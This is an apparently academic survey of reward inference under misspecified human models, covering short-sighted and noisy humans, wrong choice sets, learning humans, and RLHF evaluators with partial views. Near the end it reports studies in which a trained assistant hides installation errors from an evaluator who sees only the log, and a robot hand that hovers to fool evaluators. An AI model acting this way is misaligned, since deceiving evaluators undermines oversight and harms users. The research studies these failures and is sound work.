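A cook who slips at random makes more right choices than wrong ones, and in the two-dish kitchen the right choices eventually outweigh the wrong ones as evidence of what the cook prefers. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as always taking the nearest reward. If a robot treats these mistakes as random noise, more data can make its belief less accurate.

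Suppose the cook chooses each evening between soup, which takes five turns, and salad, which takes two, with no penalty for turns this time. Soup is worth 5 to her and salad 2, but she plans only three turns ahead, so she never considers the reward for soup and makes salad every evening. A robot that assumes she is far-sighted and Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 expects salad on 4.7% of evenings if she has her true preference, and on 95.3% if salad is worth 5 to her and soup 2. Each salad therefore lowers the log-odds of her true preference by 3. If b(θ*) starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.047 after one evening and 0.002 after two, and it tends to 0 in every run.

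Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β reduced the harm from systematic biases, but doing so can't correct this robot's error. With any β above zero, the robot treats salad as evidence for the wrong preference, and a low β only slows the decline in its belief in her true preference. If the robot knows that she plans three turns ahead, it expects salad every evening whichever dish she prefers. Its belief then correctly stays at 0.5 in every run, because her dinners don't show which of the two preferences she has.

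### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues studied errors like this by altering the calculation that a perfect planner would make. The calculation is the Bellman update, which finds the value V of each state by repeated passes:

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r_\theta(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\,\big]$$

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. All values start at zero, and each pass extends the lookahead by one step. A planner that stops after h passes therefore ignores every reward more than h steps away. Changing other parts of the equation produces other biases.

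| Part of the update that changes | Resulting human |
|---|---|
| The maximum over actions becomes a softer average | Boltzmann-rational |
| The probabilities of outcomes | Overestimates her control over chance, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| The reward | Feels losses and gains on a distorted scale (prospect bias) |
| The sum of present and future reward becomes a maximum | Cares about the best moment rather than the total |
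| The discounting, or the number of passes | Short-sighted, in one of three ways |

Chan and colleagues used simulated humans because an experimenter can't choose a real person's biases and doesn't know the person's true reward. Their first test used 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Three states carried a reward, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate preferences. The robot watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its belief exactly by Bayes' rule.

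The score was the log loss, the average of −ln b(θ*). A log loss of L corresponds to a geometric-mean belief of e^(−L). A robot that ignores the human and keeps an even prior over 64 candidates has a log loss of 4.16, which corresponds to a belief of 1/64.

### Mistaking the near reward for the better one

The second test was a 5 × 5 grid of ice with holes. The human lost 10 points for falling into a hole, and each of two reward squares was worth between 0 and 4. The human slid sideways on one move in five.

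In one case, a human who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the nearer reward because the farther one is beyond her horizon. A Boltzmann-rational human would take that path only if the nearer reward were not much smaller than the farther one. A robot that models her as Boltzmann-rational therefore infers that she values the near reward almost as much as the far one, or more, and lowers its belief in every candidate preference that makes the far reward much better. If she really does value the far reward much more, those candidates include her true preference.

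Across the random problems and in a driving task, the Boltzmann model performed so poorly on biased humans that Chan and colleagues concluded the robot could do better by skipping inference and keeping its prior. They fixed the robot's β at 10 in the random problems. A lower β would have limited the error, because β = 0 makes every action equally probable under every preference and so leaves the prior unchanged.

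The robot can usually end up with a high belief in θ* and still have a worse log loss than the prior. For example, if b(θ*) is 0.9 in 80% of runs and one in ten billion in the other 20%, the log loss is 4.69, worse than the prior's 4.16, although the arithmetic mean of b(θ*) is 0.72. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. This is reasonable if the robot will act on its belief without checking, but it makes the comparison with the prior sound more general than it is.

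The robot may not need an exact model of the bias. In many of the tests, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model. A robot that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness also beat the Boltzmann model, whether it assumed a steep discount for a human who planned a fixed number of steps ahead or the reverse.

### When short-sightedness reveals more

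If the robot models the bias correctly, a biased human can teach it more than a perfectly rational one. With 30 steps of behaviour in the random problems, every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than rational behaviour. Optimism gave the lowest loss, and Boltzmann noise at β = 10 came third. Chan and colleagues chose the best setting of each type after seeing the results, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the results don't show that biases usually help.

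The cook's short-sightedness hid which dish she preferred, but it can also help the robot learn how much she values the lesser one. Suppose the robot already knows that soup is worth 5 to her and wants to know whether salad is worth 2 or nothing. A far-sighted cook who never errs makes soup in both cases, so the robot learns nothing. The short-sighted cook makes salad every evening if it is worth 2. If salad is worth nothing to her, she sees no reward in either dish and picks at random. Each salad therefore doubles the odds that it is worth 2, and five in a row raise the robot's belief in this from 0.5 to 0.97.

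In a matching case on the icy grid, the far reward is worth 4. A rational human detours around the hole to reach it whether the near reward is worth 1 or 0, while a human who plans five steps ahead goes to the near reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0.

In the driving task, a simulated driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping up her speed. The candidates for her true preferences were four different weights on the target speed. At each moment she planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, took the first step and planned again. The robot knew how many steps ahead she planned. The last column below is inferred from the arithmetic.

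| Planning horizon | Log loss | Geometric mean of b(θ*) | Grouping of the four weights that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 | Two and two |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 | One and three |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 | All four together |

The most far-sighted driver merged between the two cars whatever her weight on speed, so she taught the robot almost nothing beyond its prior, which gave each weight a probability of 0.25. Drivers with the shorter horizons also merged if their weight on speed was low, but if it was high they went off the road to overtake the front car.

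The numbers are consistent with the robot distinguishing weights only when they lead to different behaviour. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking and two to merging, the robot can only narrow the candidates to two, and the log loss is ln 2 = 0.693. If only the highest weight leads to overtaking, the robot can identify that weight with certainty but can't separate the other three, and the log loss is ¾ ln 3 = 0.824. If all four lead to the same behaviour, the log loss is ln 4 = 1.386.

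On this account, b(θ*) levels off in each run. With a horizon of 3, it levels off at 0.5 for every driver. With a horizon of 5, it reaches 1 for the driver with the highest weight and stops at 1/3 for the others. The ordinary average over the four weights is 0.5 at both horizons, so only the geometric mean distinguishes them. Watching the same manoeuvre again wouldn't raise any of these beliefs, because the drivers do not act at random and would repeat the same actions.

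Chan and colleagues also ran a method that returns a single estimate of the weights. Its direction nearly matched the true one at a horizon of 3 (a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match) but not at a horizon of 7 (0.350). They started the search at the true weights, which helps the method, so the high score overstates the method's accuracy and the low score is more striking. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds, so if the driver planned in the same steps, even the longest horizon was only 0.7 seconds.

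### Two propositions about information

Two propositions show how large the advantage of irrational behaviour can be. Both use mutual information, which is at most ln |Θ| when there are |Θ| equally likely candidates. At that maximum, the right candidate can be identified.

The first proposition describes problems in which rational behaviour reveals nothing and some irrational rule reveals everything. In one such problem, one action always earns θ, a positive whole number, and every other action earns 0. A rational human takes the rewarding action in every state, whatever θ is. An irrational human could encode θ by using a different pattern of actions across the states for each value, and anyone who knew the code could then read off θ. Chan and colleagues concede that this kind of irrationality is contrived.

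The second proposition replaces the code with ordinary Boltzmann noise. There is one state and two actions, worth θ and 0. The rational human again always takes the first action. The Boltzmann-rational human takes it with probability

$$\pi_\theta(a_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\theta}}$$

which is different for every θ. Her error rate therefore identifies θ exactly, and the mutual information is at its maximum.

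This result concerns her complete policy, the exact probability of each action, which a robot can learn only from unlimited observations. Suppose β = 1 and the robot must decide whether θ is 5 or 6. A human with θ = 5 errs in 0.67% of her choices, and one with θ = 6 errs in 0.25%. If the true value is 5, the log-odds rise by about 0.0025 per choice on average, so the robot needs roughly 1,900 choices to raise its probability that θ = 5 from 0.5 to 0.99. It also has to know β, because her choices depend only on the product βθ.

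### How wrong an estimate a slightly wrong model can give

Nobody has an exact model of human error, so it matters in practice whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one theorem implying that it isn't and another implying that it is. The robot in the paper picks the single parameter θ̃ that makes the observed actions most probable under its model π̃, rather than keeping a belief over possible parameters. The human actually acts according to π*. The theorems compare the squared distance between θ̃ and the true parameter θ* with the KL divergence between π* and π̃.

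The negative theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a lever. For any model of the human that the robot uses, any record of actions and any tolerance ε, Hong and colleagues construct a human whose behaviour differs from the model by less than ε in every state and for every reward, yet the robot's squared error on that record is more than half the largest possible. They also require each recorded action to be the one with the highest probability density under the human's true policy, so the record doesn't consist of her rare blunders.

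This human matches the robot's model except at θ*, where tiny windows around the recorded actions have extra probability. The windows are so narrow that they hardly affect the KL divergence. Someone who knew about them would infer θ* from the record, but the robot doesn't know about them.

In the published example, an action is a number a between 0 and 1, and its reward is a^θ(1−a)^(1−θ). High actions get more reward when θ is near 1, and low actions get more when it is near 0. The human is Boltzmann-rational, except that if θ is below 0.001, she makes the actions in one tiny window a billion times more likely. The window here is a trillionth wide and surrounds a = 0.999, because the published version puts it at exactly 1, where the formula gives a reward of zero for every allowed θ. If her θ is near 0, her action falls in the window about six times in 10,000, and the KL divergence from the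 robot's model is only about 0.01. But if the robot sees a single action of 0.999, it estimates that θ is near 1.

This record moves the robot's estimate as far as it can go, but it would mislead a robot with a belief less badly. If two candidates, one near each end, start out equally likely, the action 0.999 is e times as probable under the wrong one. The belief in the true candidate therefore falls only from 0.5 to 0.27, as it would after one slip in the two-dish kitchen.

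### The linear bound

The positive theorem limits the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big) \Big]$$

The expectation on the left is over the records the human might produce, and the one on the right is over the states she visits. Halving the divergence between her behaviour and the model also halves the bound on the squared error.

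The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, to curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Once an action starts to become less probable as θ rises, it can't become more probable again at a higher θ. Hong and colleagues compare this to a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla and wouldn't switch to vanilla if chocolate got even better. The assumption can fail in simple tasks, such as their 3 × 3 grid where going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

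They also assume that a robot with the correct human model would recover θ* exactly from the record. This excludes errors that arise because different rewards can produce the same behaviour or because a short record happens to be misleading. The bound therefore covers only the error caused by the wrong model.

For a long record there is a short derivation. Let D(θ) be the average KL divergence between what the human does and what the robot's model predicts for θ. As in Berk's theorem, the estimate θ̃ ends up where D is smallest. Log-concavity makes D curve upwards around that point, so

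$$\frac{c}{2}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; D(\theta^*) - D(\tilde\theta) \;\le\; D(\theta^*)$$

The last step holds because a KL divergence is never negative. This derivation requires log-concavity only for the robot's model, whereas Hong and colleagues assume it for the human as well. Their proof has a gap because they discard a term as if it were a KL divergence. The actions in that term come from the human's behaviour under θ*, but the probabilities are those for θ̃, so the term can be positive or negative.

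The two theorems are compatible because the negative one fixes a particular record, while the positive one averages over the records the human would produce. Hong and colleagues also point out that their adversarial human violates log-concavity, but in a long record the averaging alone explains the difference. The human with the narrow window chooses an action outside it 99.94% of the time, and those actions are evidence for her true θ. Each action inside the window is individually her most likely one, but a record of only such actions is very unusual.

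The bound can be too loose to be useful. One robot in the previous section assumed β = 5 for a cook with β = 1, and it concluded that her penalty for a wasted turn was 0.2 points instead of 1, a squared error of 0.64. If the possible penalties run from 0 to 1, c is about 0.17 and the divergence is 0.77, so the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 9.3, even though no estimate in that range could have a squared error above 1.

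### Why a small error can leave no belief in the truth

The bound also doesn't directly constrain b(θ*). Suppose the robot considers two possible costs per wasted turn, 1 and 0.9. The true cost is 1, but the robot assumes β = 1.1 when the true value is 1. Under that assumption, a cost of 0.91 best fits the cook's behaviour, so the robot settles on 0.9. Its squared error is 0.01, which hardly matters in practice, but b(θ*) still tends to 0. It falls slowly because the model is nearly right, taking about 4,800 choices to go from 0.5 to 0.01.

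The robot's estimate of the reward parameter can therefore be almost right while its belief in the true preference is almost zero. A designer who mainly wants good dinners should care about how far the estimate is from the true value. The robot's near-certainty in a slightly wrong value also matters if the robot is supposed to know when to ask questions.

### What the bound implies for short-sighted people

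For a human who differs from the robot's model only in her discount factor, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, γ̃ is the discount factor in the model and γ* is the human's. This limit shrinks to zero as the two factors approach each other. It is enormous at ordinary values. With five actions, rewards up to 3, a model that discounts at 0.98 and a human who discounts at 0.9, it comes to 1,200, while a divergence of 0.77 was enough to mislead the robot about the cost of a turn. (They prove a similar result for false beliefs about outcomes.)

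The experiments used three 8 × 4 grids in which the human could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a closer square worth 1. Lava squares trapped her with no reward, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The robot had to infer only the goal's value, choosing from 64 values between 1 and 4. As her discount factor fell, she increasingly preferred the near square, and the robot's error about the goal's value grew. But the error grew less than proportionally to the divergence, and small divergences never produced large errors. Hong and colleagues computed the exact long-run frequency of each state instead of sampling behaviour, so the results have no sampling error and don't show what a robot would conclude after 20 moves.

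The other task was Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. Hong and colleagues simulated players who misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways and players who had not finished learning the game. In both cases, the reward error again increased with the divergence.

They then recorded 10 people playing and trained a program to imitate the pooled data. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers blended this imitation with a near-optimal model of the player, in varying proportions, and gave each blend to the robot. The robot located the pad better when the blend contained more of the imitation.

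This is encouraging but limited evidence about real people. The imitation program stood in for the true human, so the best blend was an exact copy of the behaviour it had to explain. A designer would not have that copy. Pooling the data also removed the differences between the 10 players. In both tasks the robot had to learn only one number, which left few ways to be wrong.

The results also look more encouraging than those of Chan and colleagues because error is measured by squared distance, which barely penalises a robot for being sure of a wrong value close to the true one. Chan and colleagues use log loss, which does penalise this.

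### Learning the bias from data

A designer who doesn't know which bias a person has could let the robot learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and predicts what the human will do. Its layers imitate passes of the Bellman update, but training can change what each pass does, so in principle the network can learn to model a short horizon or a distorted view of risk.

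A robot can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person has strange preferences or a strange way of planning, so Shah and colleagues assumed in both of their methods that the human plans in the same way on similar maps. In one method, the robot knew the reward in 7,000 examples and used them to learn how the human plans before inferring the reward in 1,000 others. In the other, the robot knew none of the rewards, so the researchers assumed that the human was close to optimal. They trained a neural network on a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

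They tested both on 14 × 14 grids with seven reward squares and 12 simulated humans. The table shows the share of the maximum reward a robot could earn by planning perfectly for the reward it had inferred.

| Human | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Network learns, some rewards known | Network learns, no rewards known | Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
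| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Short-sighted and noisy | 77.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

Learning the human's bias worked better on average than either fixed assumption, but Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the network plans poorly. When the human was optimal, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the score to 98.1%, a larger gain than learning the bias usually brought. The exact calculation also did better for the short-sighted human without noise, even though it used a wrong model of her.

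The warning that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning doesn't hold for every human in the table. The exact calculation averaged only 71.9%, because it did very badly on some of the noisy humans. For an otherwise unbiased human with Boltzmann noise, it earned 8.7%, while both learning methods earned over 90%.

The short-sighted and noisy human resembles the cook who makes salad every evening, except that the cook's choices contain no noise. A robot that treated the short-sighted human as merely noisy still earned 90.8% of the maximum. It could do this without a high b(θ*), because it mostly needed to find the best square on the map, and a human who wanders near that square often enough reveals it. The cook never makes soup, so the cook's choices don't help the robot in this way.

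### A human who is still learning what she likes

Short-sightedness may last a lifetime, but some other systematic errors fade. A person with a new film subscription tries several genres before she finds out that she likes thrillers. Her early choices are poor evidence of her preferences, and the change in how she chooses violates Ramachandran and Amir's assumption that a person's way of choosing stays the same over time.

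When the robot is considering just a few candidate preferences, a temporary error by the person only delays its learning. Suppose the cook in the two-dish kitchen has β = 1 and wants soup, but for her first 20 choices she wrongly thinks she prefers salad. If the robot doesn't know this, its log-odds of soup fall by 9.2 on average over those choices. The average log-odds return to their starting value by choice 40, and by choice 50 they correspond to a belief of 0.99 that she wants soup.

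In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what a robot can guarantee when it sees such a person's actions but not the rewards she receives. In one of their two models, she is a no-regret learner. Her regret is the total reward she has lost compared with always acting optimally, and it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, for example like √T, so her average loss per step tends to zero.

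If the person is a no-regret learner, the robot can find out what she should do but not how much she values the alternatives. For a single repeated choice, the robot can assume that her last action was the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss is then at most 1 more than hers. With many states, it can repeat her last action in each state, and its total loss exceeds hers by at most 1 per state.

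Learning the full reward is impossible in general. A person who takes the first action every time has no regret if only that action is worth anything, and also none if all the actions are equally good. No robot can tell these cases apart, so in at least one of them its total error grows in proportion to T. A robot that starts with probability 0.5 on each case and expects her to take the first action in both stays at 0.5 in every run.

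The other model is a Boltzmann-rational learner. At step t she chooses with probability proportional to exp(βR̂_t), where R̂_t is her current estimate of the reward, and her estimates approach the truth fast enough that their total error also grows more slowly than T. Because β is finite, she keeps trying every action now and then, and how often she does so reveals its value. The robot counts how often she has taken each action and inverts the Boltzmann formula. For two options, the estimated difference in value is

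$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\text{times she chose the first}}{\text{times she chose the second}}$$

Her early mistakes stay in the count but make up a shrinking share of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her total error over T steps grows like √T, the robot's grows only slightly faster, like √(T log T), so its average error per step tends to zero. The guarantee requires the robot to know β and starts only once she has tried every action.

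The guarantee is also weakest for competent people, because they rarely choose the worse options and so reveal little about how much they dislike them. Suppose a person chooses between two options worth 0.5 and −0.5, and her total error after t choices is at most √t. After 10,000 choices, the formula limits the robot's error on each option, with 95% probability, to about 0.4 if β = 1 and about 4.6 if β = 5. The real errors would normally be much smaller. The limit is higher at β = 5 because the formula divides by the probability of her rarest action, and she then picks the worse option only once in 150 choices.

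## Humans who misjudge their options or cannot see the outcome

A person can make the best choice open to her and still mislead a robot that thinks she had better options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the example of someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. Even her best attempt spills three quarters of the cup. The robot assumes she could have shown it any movement of the arm, including ones that keep the cup level, so it concludes that she wants the coffee spilled.

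### Where the alternatives enter

The movements a person is able to demonstrate form her choice set. The robot has to guess this set, and C is its guess. Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstration ξ has the probability

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi'))}$$

where r_θ(ξ) is the total reward of the movement for someone who wants θ. The guess affects only the denominator.

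Suppose a movement can spill none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the coffee. A person who wants the cup upright loses 1 point per quarter spilled, and a person who wants it emptied gains 1. With β set to 1, the user wants the cup upright but spills three quarters. The numerators lower the log-odds of "upright" by 6. If the robot knows she could have spilled only three quarters or everything, the denominators add 7, and its belief in "upright" rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If it assumes all five movements were available, the denominators add only 4, and the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.12.

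More demonstrations make the robot's error worse. If it assumes she can make all five movements, the log-odds of θ* fall by 2 each time she spills three quarters and by 4 each time she spills everything. Those are the only things she can do, so b(θ*) tends to 0 in every run. If the robot assumes the right set of movements, b(θ*) tends to 1 on the same demonstrations.

Jonnavittula and Losey recommend underestimating the person's set of options rather than overestimating it. They prove that, when the person never errs, a robot that assumes too large a set can end with zero belief in the person's true preferences, b(θ*) = 0, while a robot that assumes too small a set at worst learns nothing. If the set contains only the movement the person showed, that movement has probability 1 under every preference, so the belief stays at the prior however often the person repeats it.

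The robot can't wait for her to reveal her choice set, because she is trying to show what she wants. If she can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that she flips it even once in 50 demonstrations. So Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm invents alternatives that she could probably have produced. It adds small random changes to her movement, and it looks for similar movements that need fewer joystick commands and for others in which she holds the joystick steadier. In the coffee task, these clumsier versions spill more than she did, so her demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup level.

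The researchers tested this with 10 students, who used a two-axis joystick to teach a seven-jointed arm three tasks. Each task was made impossible to demonstrate properly. In the coffee task, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. In another, the students couldn't rotate the arm around an obstacle. In the third, they had to stack a marker while the arm's motion was noisy. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The robot with the invented alternatives estimated the true reward more accurately than one that assumed any movement was possible and one that considered only random changes. The students also rated it higher (p < 0.01). The study was small, and it tested the method where its main assumption was true, since the students really were at the limit of what the controls allowed.

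### Which errors about the options do harm

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) compared different errors a robot can make about a human's choice set. A simulated human chose the best route available to her across a grid with lava. The robot inferred her reward, once with her real choice set and once with a wrong one, and then planned its own route. Regret is the reward lost because of the wrong set, so it is negative when the error helps.

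| Can the human take the best route in either set? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller than hers | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger than hers | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlaps hers | −0.001 |
| No | Larger than hers | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlaps hers | 2.059 |

The median was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The last mean comes largely from a few of the 24 trials, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In the worst cases, the human's choice is the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot moves its belief directly away from the truth. In the coffee example, if the robot also forgets that she could have flipped the cup, three quarters becomes the largest spill it thinks possible, and its belief in "upright" falls to 0.05 instead of 0.12.

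Freedman and colleagues prove that some of these errors cancel on average. Suppose the human would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. The loss from one mistake then equals the gain from the other, so the expected regret is zero. But a designer who overestimates people's abilities will do so consistently, which makes one mistake more likely than the other, so the errors need not cancel.

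They suggest guessing a large set, unlike Jonnavittula and Losey, but the two recommendations suit different people. A large set did no harm on average when the human could take the best route. The user with the joystick can't, and for someone like her the table shows a better result with a small set (0.04 against 0.228), although the results vary too much within each row for that difference to be reliable. Inventing alternatives doesn't guarantee a small set, since a random change to her movement could produce one that spills less coffee than any she can make.

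The papers also report different effects on confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too large a set of alternatives makes the robot overconfident, and their simulations show the same effect. Freedman and colleagues found that it usually made the robot underconfident. The difference may arise because the proof takes β to infinity, where an extra alternative can only rule preferences out. At a finite β, an alternative that closely resembles the chosen one also dilutes the evidence, as the second bowl of tomatoes did in the kitchen.

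### What the person did not know

A person may also overlook an option she could take. In another example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes she compared it with the cheaper, larger packet beside it infers that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Steinhardt and Evans made the general argument in a 2017 essay that inverse reinforcement learning checks a model against a person's actions but uses it to infer her values, which can't be observed. If the model is wrong about what she could do or what she knew, the learner can still predict her actions well by attributing strange values to her. For example, if she didn't do something because it was impossible, the learner may infer that she strongly prefers not to do it.

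In one example, a person walks to a café that has already closed. If the robot assumes she knew it was closed, it infers that she wanted the walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Each explanation leads to a different conclusion about the person's values.

Accurate prediction is weak evidence that a model has a person's preferences right. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors about her plan may predict less accurately. By Berk's theorem, the robot's belief concentrates on whichever candidate predicts best.

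More data helps if the person's ignorance is temporary. Suppose walking to a closed café is worth 1 point less than staying at home to someone who wants coffee, and 1 point more to someone who wants a walk. If a person who wants coffee walks there without knowing the café is closed, the robot's belief in "coffee" falls from 0.5 to 0.27 at β = 1. Once she learns the opening hours, she mostly stays at home when the café is closed, and the belief rises towards 1. The shopper who never notices the cheaper packet gives the robot the same misleading evidence every week, so its belief in her true preference tends to 0. Similarly, a robot may come to believe that a person who keeps forgetting her passwords enjoys resetting them.

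### Judging a language model by its log

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. An evaluator compares two pieces of the model's work and picks the one that seems better, and the learning system infers a reward from many such choices. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the evaluator sees only part of what the model did.

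Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its total reward to the evaluator, and o what she observes. She forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened. (This is the human's belief about events, not the robot's belief b about her preferences.) She then prefers one observation to another with probability

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(BG)(o) - (BG)(o')\big]\Big), \qquad (BG)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

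where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the Boltzmann model for two options, applied to what she expects rather than to what happened. The standard method assumes that she saw everything. If each s always produces the same observation, that method learns how good the work looks to her, (BG)(o), in place of G(s).

In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which makes a failure, say, 1 point worse for the user. The evaluator reads only the log, where a hidden failure looks the same as stopping after the drivers. Let p be the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when she sees such a log. She values that log at 1 − 6p, and a log with a visible failure at −4. The table assumes half of the attempts succeed.

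| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True average reward | Apparent reward if p = 0.5 | Apparent reward if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

Training on her choices produces an assistant that hides errors whenever p is below 5/6. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the assistant should stop, but with p = 0.9 it tries CUDA and shows the errors, because she would suspect a cover-up if it stopped. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if training on appearances leads to worse behaviour than training on the true reward, at least one of these failures must be present.

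In this example, more comparisons lower b(θ*). Suppose the robot is unsure whether hiding a failure makes it 1 point worse for her, which is true, or 1 point better. She compares a hidden failure, whose log looks clean, with a visible one. With p = 0.5 and β = 1, she picks the clean log 88% of the time, and a robot that thinks she saw both failures subtracts 1 from the log-odds of the truth each time she does. After ten comparisons, the log-odds average −7.6.

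### What a correct model of the evaluator leaves open

If the robot knows how she interprets each log, it can learn her preference from the same comparisons. A person who liked hidden failures would pick the clean log 95% of the time instead of 88%, so about 110 choices raise the robot's belief in her true preference from 0.5 to roughly 0.99.

But some preferences stay indistinguishable even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of her beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that a reward total G̃ produces exactly the same choices as the true G if and only if

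$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The constant c doesn't change which behaviour is best. G′ is a change in the rewards that averages to zero under her belief for every observation she might make. The condition involving Γ means G′ must also be a sum of rewards for individual states.

A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The person sees only the log, and both versions are worth 11 points to her. Someone who considered the versions equally likely but valued the one with suppressed errors at 111 and the other at −89 would make all the same choices, because those values also average 11. If the robot starts out considering these two preferences equally likely and no others possible, its belief in her true preferences, b(θ*), stays at 0.5 in every run. A robot that acts on the wrong preferences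 will hide errors. To tell the two apart, it would need her to see the commands as well as the log.

A hidden step doesn't always cause this problem. In another example, a successful installation of NumPy, a Python library, leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing Python. The robot can learn how much the evaluator values stopping there from her choices about other, unambiguous logs, and then work out how much she values a successful NumPy installation.

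Lang and colleagues tried both examples with a simulated evaluator, in two settings each. A robot that assumed the evaluator saw everything never learned the best behaviour, while one with the right model of her view learned it in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity led it to hide errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted ambiguity there too. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the model of her beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward. As in the work of Hong and colleagues, this limits the error in the estimate but doesn't guarantee a high b(θ*).

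*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's belief as a list of features and how strongly she thinks each is present, since nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. The paper cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand only hovered in front of a ball, but evaluators watching a video approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A robot that knew what the evaluators believed could attribute their approval to grasping.

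The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the observations together span every combination of features that can occur. If she always believes that two features appear together and in equal strength, her feedback reveals only their combined value. Lang and Forré show that the robot's model needn't match her beliefs exactly, as long as it can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Their work is theoretical, and they haven't tested their proposal to build such models from large pretrained AI systems.

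### What labellers think the system can do

An evaluator can see everything in a clip and still judge it by what she expects to happen later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but dangerous for a clumsy one, so her preference between clips of the two roads depends on how well she thinks the trained car will drive.

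The person is modelled as Boltzmann-rational, and she values each action by assuming that the car will then drive as she expects. If she is wrong and misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ at a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The proof of this bound assumes that her choices contain no noise and that the system obeys all of them.

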